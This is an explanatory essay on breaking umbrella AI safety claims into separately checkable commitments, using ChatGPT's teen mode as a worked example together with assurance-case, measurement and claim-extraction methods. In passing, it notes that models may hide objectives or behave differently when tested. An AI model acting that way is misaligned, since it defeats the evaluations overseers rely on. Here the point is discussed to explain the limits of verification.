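# Breaking umbrella AI safety claims into commitments that can be checked separately

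## Umbrella safety claims and the commitments inside them

An umbrella claim about an AI system is a broad statement that combines several distinct assertions, such as "Our assistant is safe for teenagers." A parent will probably take this to mean that the company tested the assistant on the subjects that endanger teenagers, that an age filter moves young users into a restricted version, and that someone at the company will act when a family complains. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The company may have run all its tests while the filter still leaves thirteen-year-olds in the adult version, or the filter may work while nobody reads the complaints. In either case the claim is only partly true, and no single check can settle it.

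In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and reported mixed results in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no alert reached the parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described how the institute tested the age filter. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, discussing puberty and middle-school homework and finally stating that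 the user was 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

Even "helps a teenager in crisis" contains separate commitments, and in testing one improved while another got worse. Fowler reported that after the launch ChatGPT more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, but that for prompts clinicians had flagged as needing a hotline, the share of replies that named one fell from 33% to 23%.

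OpenAI rejects much of this. It told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the alert testing was done before the accounts were fully linked. Fowler responds that alerts also failed well after that window. The institute may also have a conflict of interest, since Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

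A component is one assertion or promise that results from splitting an umbrella claim, and it can be true or false independently of the others. A commitment is a component that promises conduct, now or under a stated condition, so the company can keep or break it. Safety engineers already read broad claims this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on written arguments that tie a safety claim to evidence, treats the claim that a system is "acceptably safe" as a placeholder for more specific subclaims. Its example concerns a system for summarising documents inside approved enterprise environments. That claim is much narrower than the sentence about teenagers because it names a task and a setting, but it still needs splitting.

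Verification is different from evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, counting how often a chatbot names a hotline is evaluation. The count can also be used for verification, but only if the company has made a claim about hotlines that the count could confirm or refute.

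An outsider is anyone who does not work for the developer. A parent with a free account and an auditor who reads confidential records under contract are both outsiders, but they can verify very different things. The institute's alert and age-filter tests used accounts any family could open. OpenAI replied to the finding on crisis referrals with its own larger-scale data, which it said showed hotline resources appearing more often to users under 18. Both findings may be right, because the first is a share of replies to selected prompts and the second describes real traffic, but someone with an ordinary account can reproduce only the first.

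### Facts, promises and forecasts

The assertions inside an umbrella claim need different evidence depending on whether they describe the present, promise conduct or predict a result. OpenAI's August announcement includes all three kinds.

The company wrote that the system automatically places people in the teen version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. This is a claim about what the system does now. An outsider can open an account, give an age and see what happens, though the result applies only to the version running that day.

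The company also wrote that it would "measure and publish what we are learning". This promise can only be checked against what the company does after launch day, and even that may be hard to judge because the announcement gives no date or list of measures.

A forecast predicts an outcome that the company does not control. The announcement comes close to making a forecast when it presents scheduled study hours as a way to turn better study habits into a routine. Testing that would require following teenagers who have the feature for months and comparing them with others who don't. Until then, the best available evidence is the record of similar tools. OpenAI mentions promising gains in student performance from its own early evaluation, but gains in learning are little evidence about habits.

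A fair amount of safety language fits none of these forms cleanly. The safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content, and other features are "meant to reduce risk". Such phrases state only a purpose, though readers may take them as claims about results. An internal design document would be enough to prove them, even if exposure never fell.

Umbrella claims can take the form of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made starting in 2023, which included a duty to ensure that products are safe before public release. Nobody can say whether a company kept that commitment without first deciding what "safe" required.

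Part of that decision is a value judgement. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. The Youth AI Safety Institute set its own threshold of 95% for crisis referrals on five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. OpenAI's announcement contains no corresponding number, so the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the product is safe.

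Testing also cannot verify every claim about the present. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of a model's outputs work for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of an ability, but fail for claims that a hidden property is absent. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" when no independent party can reproduce the check, or when the evidence is the wrong kind for the conclusion, and they add that a fragile claim may well be true. Most of what a parent wants to know about a teenager's chatbot is easier to check. For example, a person can observe whether an alert arrives.

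### Four kinds of component

Components also differ in subject. Four kinds cover most of what companies assert.

Data components concern what a developer trains on and what it does with users' information. One example is "We do not train on teenagers' conversations unless a parent agrees." The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, alleges that ChatGPT's default setting allows the product to improve itself from consumers' conversations. Even a perfect age filter would not affect whether that allegation is true.

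Testing components describe what the developer measured and how. One example is OpenAI's statement that it has added evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, which are the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. That statement can be true even if the scores on those evaluations are poor.

Safeguard components describe controls that operate while people use the product. For example, OpenAI says linked parents receive safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations".

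Remedy components describe how the company answers complaints, repairs faults, or withdraws the product after something goes wrong. An example would be a promise that a staff member will reply within two working days when a parent reports a harmful conversation. Remedy is the easiest part of "safe" to forget until a family needs it, and the August announcement contains no such promise.

A component about any subject can take the form of a fact or a commitment. The examples below are invented and concern the assistant in the opening sentence.

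| Kind | As a statement of present fact | As a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains no conversations from under-18 accounts | We will delete a teenager's conversations within 30 days of a request |
| Testing | We ran our self-harm tests on the version now on sale | We will repeat those tests before every update |
| Safeguards | An account with a stated age under 18 opens in the restricted version | We will alert a linked parent within an hour if a teenager describes a plan for suicide |
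| Remedies | A staffed complaints desk handles reports from parents | We will switch off a feature while we investigate a serious injury |

### Why companies bundle, and what it costs

Some bundling is innocent, because an advertisement has room for only a sentence and few parents want to read a long list. "Safe" also sells better than "refused explicit role-play in our tests". Tom Siegel, who heads the Youth AI Safety Institute, told Fried that the August launch felt like "much more of a marketing announcement" without the engineering to back it, although he also thought the plan could still lead the industry.

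Legal caution is probably another reason. A precise statement is easier to disprove than a vague one, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer broad words, or narrow words with hedges such as "limited" and "may". This preference tends to reverse once a dispute begins. When Florida sued OpenAI, the company evidently had a list of specific protections ready. Its reply, as reported by ABC 17 News, named four: a more protective experience for minors, an age prediction tool, a rule that sends users of uncertain age to the protective version, and tools for parents.

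Developers may also be unsure how strong a precise claim they could defend. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each. Some of the material that would support a precise claim, such as prompts for probing dangerous abilities, is also risky to publish. These are decent reasons to state a claim with its limits, but weaker reasons to fall back on the word "safe".

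When a safety claim bundles several commitments, the buyer doesn't know which of them to rely on. Study Hours, a feature of ChatGPT for Teens, lets a parent choose times when the chatbot guides a student through problems and holds back the answer. The institute found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from the message, and counted that as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that the exit was intentional. The August announcement supports the company, since it says only that the mode is "on by default" at the chosen times. But a parent who had heard the general message about protection could easily have expected that a teenager couldn't leave the mode.

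According to the announcement, stating an age between 13 and 17 is enough for the age filter to place a user in the teen version automatically. The testers repeatedly stated an age in the chat. OpenAI has since said that its system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added content protections in the meantime. The trial Fowler described lasted one week, so it does not refute the filter as OpenAI now describes it, but it does count against the filter as a parent would have understood it from the announcement.

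Regulators face the same problem when they sue. Florida's complaint, which relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenage use. The state has to establish what that assurance conveyed before it can show that the product fell short of it, and OpenAI can answer a charge about the product as a whole by pointing to the parts that work.

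Umbrella safety claims can also put more careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies make the same safety claim about teenagers, but only one has paid for clinicians, repeated testing and a complaints desk. A school comparing the two products cannot see the difference. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe the result as adverse selection, in which responsible developers carry higher costs while less cautious ones make similar claims for less. To address this, they propose frontier AI auditing, where independent experts with access to confidential information verify what the companies claim.

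### The call for verifiable claims

The idea of holding AI developers to smaller, more precise claims owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report published that April by dozens of researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups. Many technology companies were adopting ethics principles at the time, but the report argued that these principles were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company's actions matched them. Passengers trust aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions behind them, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough to earn that trust. The report asked developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. It made ten recommendations for tools to support such claims, from outside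 audits to secure hardware.

The sample claims given by Brundage and colleagues vary in how easily they can be checked. "The cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" is a loose statement of present fact. A promise to follow the company's specified data usage protocols is a commitment, and a fairly checkable one if the protocols are public. The last claim on the list, a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, is an umbrella claim. Brundage and colleagues thought vagueness was perhaps the most serious obstacle to verification, ahead of the technology's complexity and the speed of its development. They feared that without verifiable claims, developers would race to the bottom and the public would swing between blind trust and blind rejection. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not be enough without public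 bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Official bodies have meanwhile named the parts of the larger words. The best-known American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, in its AI Risk Management Framework, now under revision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

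- validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the rest
- safety
- security, together with resilience
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control
- explainability and interpretability
- accountability and transparency

NIST's list of seven characteristics helps anyone who wants to split "trustworthy" into parts, because it shows what a company may have left out, but it does not set a pass mark. NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard: a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The conditions must be defined for each system, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It also warns that working on the characteristics one at a time will not ensure trustworthiness, since improving one can worsen another.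 For example, a technique that protects privacy can lower accuracy. A company could therefore write a truthful paragraph under each of the seven headings without stating what result would have stopped it from releasing the product.

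## Four methods for splitting an umbrella claim

NIST's seven headings come with no procedure for turning them into checkable claims. Four fields have such procedures. In measurement theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, an evaluator starts with a test result and works out what it can support. Safety engineers start with the conclusion and build an argument down to the evidence. A group led by two German organisations starts with a value, such as transparency, and works down to something an inspector can observe. Fact-checkers start with the company's own words. For the claim "Our assistant is safe for teenagers", the four procedures give noticeably different lists of commitments, especially on data and remedies.

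### Measurement theory: what a test result supports

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts measurement theory to AI systems. An evaluator takes a claim and the test results a company offers for it, and judges how much of the claim those results support. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a construct, an abstract property that can't be measured directly, or about something directly measurable, which psychologists call a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, while accuracy on the questions in one algebra textbook is a criterion. The evaluator then writes out the claim in full before reviewing the evidence.

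The same result can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. Suppose a model reliably solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues regard that as reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, because Olympiad problems often require similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability.

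To judge the fit between claim and evidence, they use five kinds of validity. For a test that sends the teenagers' assistant prompts about a crisis, the questions would be these:

- Content validity: do the prompts cover all the relevant cases, such as eating disorders as well as suicide?
- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with an accepted standard, such as clinicians' ratings, or predict a later outcome?
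- Construct validity: does a good score reflect safety, or only a habit of adding a hotline number to every reply?
- External validity: would the results hold outside the test, for example in long conversations full of slang?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people act on the score? A company with a referral target might train its assistant to end every difficult conversation with a phone number.

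Content and external validity always need checking. How much the other types of validity matter depends on how far the claim is from what the evaluator measured. If a company says only how its assistant did on a certain type of prompt, a test with such prompts measures that directly. If the claim concerns another measurable outcome, such as how many teenagers call a hotline, the evaluator has to show that the score predicts it. A claim about safety itself needs the most support. Scores should agree with other measures of safety and shouldn't simply rise with something unrelated, such as reply length.

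*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by the same researchers, uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It only partly supports a claim about specialised science in general, because the questions cover three subjects in a single format. It gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

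The same steps apply to Fowler's figures on crisis referrals. The claim that ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of its replies to the flagged prompts barely goes beyond the measurement. The claim that ChatGPT seldom refers teenagers in crisis to a hotline needs external validity, and OpenAI's data on real traffic are some evidence against it. "ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers" is a claim about a construct, so a critic must also argue that referrals are part of safety and that 23% is too low. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold can invalidate a claim even when the measurement is perfect.

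The method works least well on companies' broadest claims. To validate a claim about a construct, an evaluator needs a map of how it relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Psychologists have spent decades on such maps for human intelligence, and Salaudeen and colleagues concede that AI evaluation lacks an explicit one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) applies their framework to properties such as situational awareness but leaves out criterion validity, because no gold-standard measures exist for comparison. Claims about teenage safety are probably easier to validate, since clinicians can at least judge whether a reply was appropriate. An evaluator who starts from a set of prompts may also overlook parts of a claim that don't involve prompts, such as how the company handles complaints.

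### Assurance cases and the completeness claim

An assurance case breaks a top claim into a tree of subclaims, with evidence at the bottom. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, uses a definition that requires the argument to show that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. By that standard, "safe for teenagers" is incomplete as a top claim because it doesn't specify the version, country or use. The paper treats the most capable models as safety-critical in some deployments, and it stresses that a safety case continues from the start of development until the system is retired. A chatbot's developer would therefore have to revisit the argument at every update.

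For the steps between top and bottom, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived a set of standard moves from the structure of real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, list five:

- Concretion replaces an abstract claim with a specific one. "Safe for teenagers" might become "The current version, used in English by people aged 13 to 17, does not encourage self-harm, sexual role-play or dangerous dieting."
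- Decomposition breaks a claim into subclaims, here one for each harm.
- Substitution swaps a claim for an equivalent or more useful one. Engineers who tested a trial version can make a claim about the product on sale if they show that the two are identical.
- Calculation derives one figure from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a test, review or analysis to a claim at the bottom of the tree.

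Calculation is the least familiar of these methods outside engineering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the age filter places 95% of teenagers in the restricted version, which handles 98% of crisis conversations properly, and that the adult version handles 80% properly. The overall share of teenagers' crisis conversations handled properly is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971, so about 2.9% go wrong. The 5% of teenagers the filter misses account for roughly a third of those failures. This calculation is right only if the filter misses teenagers in crisis no more often than others, and if the teenagers it catches and those it misses have crisis conversations equally often.

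Assumptions like these are what Bloomfield and Rushby call side-claims. Nearly every step in the tree has one, and the subclaims together with the side-claim should logically entail the claim above them:

(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ and S) ⇒ P

Here P is the parent claim, C₁ to Cₙ are the subclaims and S is the side-claim. When the step is a decomposition, S is often a completeness claim, which says that the subclaims together cover everything the umbrella claim asserts. Without it, every subclaim can be true while the umbrella claim is false. A company might verify that its assistant never encourages self-harm, sexual role-play or dangerous dieting, and a 14-year-old might still give up her friends to talk to it all evening. If "safe" covers emotional dependence, the company's list was incomplete, and more testing of the three listed harms would not have shown that.

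A completeness claim needs evidence, such as incident records or a survey of harms by people who treat teenagers. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to flag any step that falls short of strict deduction and examine it with special care. Almost any decomposition of "safe for teenagers" will fall short of that standard, and it is harder to say whether anyone can make one complete in practice. Splitting by parts of the product requires a further side-claim that parts which work separately also work together. Account linking and parental alerts can each work as designed and still leave a family without alerts for the hours that linking takes.

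A missing completeness claim is easy to overlook even in formal work. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes machine-readable safety assertions with six fields: an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. Software uses these assertions to keep a safety case up to date. In an example about a system that looks up documents before it answers, the property "truthful" depends on accurate data and good retrieval. Zhao's formula makes these two properties necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient. The deployment check, however, appears to pass the system as truthful once there is evidence for both. A model can still misreport accurate documents, so the check also needs a completeness claim that the two properties together are enough, which the formula doesn't contain.

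Evidence also varies in weight. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim, which states what a test found, from the useful claim, which states what the finding means. One of their measures for the support that evidence E gives a useful claim C is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Twenty alerts that all arrive are strong evidence, because a system that dropped half its alerts would deliver all twenty only about once in a million trials. If a model could hide an objective perfectly, a clean test result would be no evidence that it has none, because the result would be equally probable either way. The ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0, which expresses Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests numerically.

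To guard against one-sided arguments, the method lets anyone add a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim or a step. The developer must refute it or openly accept it as a residual risk. For example, "A teenager may borrow a parent's account" is a defeater for the whole age filter. Even so, the developer usually writes the case and chooses the concretion at the top, so the argument may be sound but prove only a narrow claim.

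### From values to observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a model with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The model starts with a value, such as transparency. A criterion is a condition that defines when the value is fulfilled (psychologists use the word differently). An indicator is a narrow question with a decidable answer that stands for part of a broader claim. Researchers who scored companies' White House commitments used 30 indicators. Observables are the graded answers to an indicator's question. For transparency, one criterion is disclosure of where data sets came from, and one indicator is whether the company has documented the data's origin. The answers range from comprehensive logging with version control to no logging.

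The six values on the group's proposed label don't include safety, so anyone splitting the teenager claim must write that branch themselves. The value might be protection from serious harm, and a criterion might be that a teenager in danger reaches an adult who can help. An indicator could be "Does a linked parent receive an alert when a teenager describes a plan for suicide?" The best observable could be an alert within an hour in every trial, the middle one an alert within a day in most trials, and the worst no alert.

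The group acknowledges that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People have to argue for each criterion and indicator, and each argument involves value judgements. In the group's example, residents who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for the drinkers than for the fish. Parental alerts cause a similar conflict. A fast, detailed alert scores well on protection from harm but badly on privacy, because it passes on what a teenager wrote in confidence.

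*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a specification for VDE, the German electrical engineering association that co-led the group. The specification allows up to seven grades for each indicator, A to G, and marks some as "anchor" indicators, which decide whether a product meets a criterion at all. It sets no minimum grades for a given level of risk, so a buyer could learn that an assistant gets a C for alerts but not whether a C is good enough for a thirteen-year-old.

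Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, argue that the model lacks a level of principles between values and criteria. They say a value describes a desirable state, while a principle tells someone how to act. Adding principles helps with finding commitments, because a principle such as "the company must respond when a parent reports harm" names the party that could fail, which a value such as "teenagers' well-being" does not. They tried their version on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a face-swapping system, and they expect developers will have to adapt the indicators to each new context.

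This method is the most likely to bring in data and remedies, because its list includes privacy and accountability from the start. One weakness is that the AI Ethics Impact Group treats indicators only as necessary conditions, so a product can do well on all of them without fulfilling the value. Another is that indicators about procedure are easy to satisfy on paper. The group warns of "fig leaf behaviour", especially by large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and therefore combines questions about process with questions about the system. A written complaints policy would satisfy a question about process, but showing that the complaints desk works requires a record of its replies to parents.

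### Extracting claims from the text

Researchers who check long chatbot answers split the text into simple claims, look for evidence on each one and then combine the verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge such a split by three properties. Entailment means that if the original text is true, every extracted claim is true. Coverage means that the claims capture all the verifiable information and leave out the rest. Given a sentence about the iconic American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, a good extractor keeps the two counts and drops "iconic". The third property is that each claim stands alone, with enough context to keep a checker from reaching the wrong verdict. If John Smith backs government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, the bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could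 send a checker to evidence about healthcare, where he may oppose it.

The Claimify tool uses a language model in three stages. It removes unverifiable content, looks for ambiguous wording, and then splits what remains into separate claims. If readers would be unlikely to agree on one reading of a sentence, the tool discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with the models tested.

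The first stage would probably reject "Our assistant is safe for teenagers", and the method would then return an empty list. That result is sensible for a fact-checker, but it leaves a serious gap for a parent, since a company could avoid this kind of check by writing vaguely.

The method works better on detailed text. It splits OpenAI's sentence about its age filter into two claims, one for users whose age the system estimates and one for users who state their age. The second claim doesn't specify how long the switch may take, because OpenAI's announcement gave no time limit. The verdict on the institute's one-week trial depends on how long is allowed.

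Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in two states can be split into one claim per state, and then into fragments as trivial as "California exists". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) instead matches the size of the subclaims to what the checker can handle. Its system produced 8.14 subclaims on average and scored 71.75% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. Two other systems averaged 22.92 and 1.66 subclaims, and both scored about six points lower. The systems differed in other ways too, so the number of subclaims may not explain the whole gap.

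One danger of heavy splitting is that a true claim becomes more likely to fail the check. On some of their datasets, Magomere and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the checker finds support for every subclaim. Suppose a checker recognises a true subclaim 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A wholly true claim split into 8 parts would then pass about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and one split into 23 parts would pass about 31% of the time.

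### The teenager claim in components

The table below shows the claim split by each of the four methods. To give the fact-checkers' method something to extract, the example includes two added details from the invented company's product page: users who give an age under 18 get a restricted version, and parents receive alerts in an emergency.

| Kind | Component | Method that produces it | Difficulty under another method |
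|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains no conversations from under-18 accounts | Values to observables, under privacy | A safety engineer may leave it out, since a breach need not make any reply dangerous |
| Data | The company deletes a teenager's conversations within 30 days of a request | Values to observables, under privacy | Claim extraction finds no such promise in the text |
| Testing | The version on sale named a hotline in a stated share of replies to a stated set of crisis prompts | Measurement theory | In an assurance case this is only a measured claim |
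| Testing | The test results hold for teenagers' ordinary conversations | Measurement theory; assurance case, by substitution | Claim extraction finds nothing about it in the text |
| Safeguards | An account with a stated age under 18 opens in the restricted version | Claim extraction; assurance case | Measurement theory: a correct label does not show that the user is safer |
| Safeguards | The restricted version does not encourage self-harm, sexual role-play or dangerous dieting | Assurance case, by concretion | A fact-checker would split it into three claims |
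| Safeguards | A linked parent gets an alert within an hour if a teenager describes a plan for suicide | Values to observables; claim extraction, for the alert alone | The teenager's privacy counts against it |
| Remedies | A staff member answers a parent's report of harm within two working days | Values to observables, under accountability | A prompt test gives no evidence about it |
| Remedies | The company switches off a feature while it investigates a serious injury | Assurance case, as a response to residual risk | Claim extraction finds no such promise in the text |
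| Whole list | The components above cover everything that "safe for teenagers" asserts | Assurance case, as the completeness claim | Claim extraction covers only what the text states |

The methods differ most in the direction of the logic. In claim extraction, the original sentence must entail each component, whereas in an assurance case, the components and the completeness claim must together entail the original sentence. Someone who wants to refute the umbrella claim therefore needs only one false component that the claim entails, while a company that wants to prove it needs every component and the completeness claim to be true. One list will rarely serve both purposes. For example, if the company took 40 days to delete a conversation, it would have missed a reasonable standard, but few people would conclude that the assistant was unsafe.

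The methods also lead to different conclusions about whether a component makes teenagers safer. An inspector using the grades suggested above would give a fast parental alert the top mark. A safety engineer might enter the same alert as a defeater, because some teenagers are in danger from the parent who would receive it. Measurement theory can help only if someone finds out what happens to families after an alert, which a count of delivered alerts doesn't show. The company has to decide who should receive the alert before an inspector can usefully grade its speed.

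Anyone splitting an umbrella claim could also mark which words the claimant stated and which were inferred. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify puts square brackets around words it inferred from context, since these are less reliable than stated ones. In the row on alerts, the company's own text covers the alert, but "within an hour" would go in brackets. Most of the other rows would be entirely in brackets. The brackets would matter if someone alleged a breach. A parent who waits a week for an answer has good grounds to say that the assistant is less safe than the company claimed, but not that the company broke a promise, since it never promised to reply in two working days.

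## What a component must state before anyone can check it

"A linked parent gets an alert within an hour if a teenager describes a plan for suicide" is one of the more precise components of the teenager claim, but an outsider testing it would still have to guess some of the terms. These include whether it matters if the parent linked the account that morning or a year ago, whether nineteen alerts out of twenty counts as success, and whether the company promised to do anything if no alert came.

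A checkable component answers eight questions:

- Version and product: which model is the claim about, in which product and with which settings?
- Property: what exactly is supposed to be true?
- Threshold: which result would confirm the claim, and which would refute it?
- Conditions: for which users, languages and situations does it hold?
- Period of validity: from what date, and until when?
- Evidence: what did the company rely on, and has it kept the records?
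- Inspection: who may see the evidence or repeat the test?
- Consequence: what will the company do if the claim proves false?

Published lists of what a safety claim must state overlap but don't match. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, considers a claim ready for audit when a reader can identify its subject, scope, threat model (who could cause the harm and how), threshold, evidence and consequence for a decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to attach a "claim inventory" to any paper about the safety of a leading model. The inventory would give each claim's scope, the material needed to evaluate it, who may see that material, and what remains uncertain. Neither list includes an expiry date, although chatbots can change every few weeks.

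### What goes wrong when a field is missing

A model's name is not enough to identify a product. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface changes that OpenAI adds to the ordinary ChatGPT when it knows or suspects that a user is a teenager. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that it is not a separate app or model. OpenAI can change any of these additions without changing the model. It also introduced them gradually, so the testers had to confirm that their accounts had the new mode before rerunning their prompts.

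A component must state which version of the model was tested, because a company can otherwise test one version and sell another, even in good faith. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, approves of OpenAI's published caveat that it had tested a near-final version of o1 and that the released version could perform differently because of its final parameters and system prompt. The difference can be much larger, as in an invented example by Vishwarupe and colleagues where the tested model has its refusals relaxed and all its other safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the score comes from a setup that no customer will use.

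If a property is vague, a company can choose how to measure it afterwards. After the August launch, Fowler reported a referral rate of 23% for hotlines alone, while the rate for referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional was 58%. According to the institute's summary, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals, evidently using a broader definition of a referral. A company that promised to "refer teenagers in crisis to help" could do badly on one of these measures and tolerably on another.

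Adding numbers doesn't always make the property clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a sample claim that a training method "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, with a confidence interval of 19.4 to 26.7 percentage points. They presumably meant "raises", but a checker who took the verb literally would look for the opposite result.

Without a threshold, no test result can contradict the claim. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that "Age prediction is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Decoder reported that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. Neither the help page nor OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) sets a standard by which 12% would count as a failure.

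In the same January announcement, OpenAI wrote that it defaults to a safer experience "when we are not confident about someone's age". The institute's testers stayed in the adult version after typing that they were 13, but they can't show that OpenAI broke this rule, because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it has to be. A threshold should also cover errors in both directions, because a company could catch every teenager by restricting everybody. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults the filter tagged as teenagers.

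Whether a claim is true often depends on the conditions. Fowler's team received four alerts in its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and none on new accounts. "ChatGPT alerts linked parents" is therefore true for some families but was false for those in the test who had just signed up. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting tests, similarly notes that a claim of multilingual support does not establish which languages the developer tested.

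Claims also go out of date. The lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) warn companies that an accurate statement about AI may become inaccurate as models, datasets and suppliers' software change. A claim based on Fowler's hotline figure from before the August launch would have been out of date within weeks. A statement of present fact should name the one version it describes, but a commitment has to cover every version released during a stated period, or the company could escape it with an update.

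A developer with poor records may have to withdraw a claim even if nobody shows that it was false. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) re-examined a test of models that interpret medical images. The test's prompts, images, patient group, outputs, annotations, analysis and released files differed from what had been reported. Recalculation corrected three figures, but the other defects remained, and nobody had kept the exact identities of some models. The paper withdraws every claim about safety, clinical performance, ranking and the effect of prompts.

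A company can also describe its evidence well without letting anyone see it. Samadi's framework therefore gives a document one score for how clearly it states a claim and a separate label for how much confidence the evidence deserves. Any work the company hasn't reported earns little or no credit.

"Independent experts reviewed our safeguards" leaves open whether the experts read the logs or sat through a presentation. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that an evaluation's results depend on its context as well as its technical method, which is a reason to state who did the checking and on what terms. Naming a regulator as the inspector may not be enough. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) judges that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading disclosures of training data.

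If the company names no consequence for a failed check, the failure may change nothing. Samadi writes that thresholds without a consequence become "descriptive rather than operational". A parent could prove that alerts don't arrive, and the company could still leave the product and the claim unchanged.

### How often published claims can be checked

Two studies from 2026 estimate how often published claims meet tests of this kind. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. On a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility, 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and no access to the evaluation context. Ambiguous wording would mostly affect the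 property and the threshold in the list above. Incomplete protocol descriptions leave gaps in the version or conditions, and missing access affects evidence and inspection.

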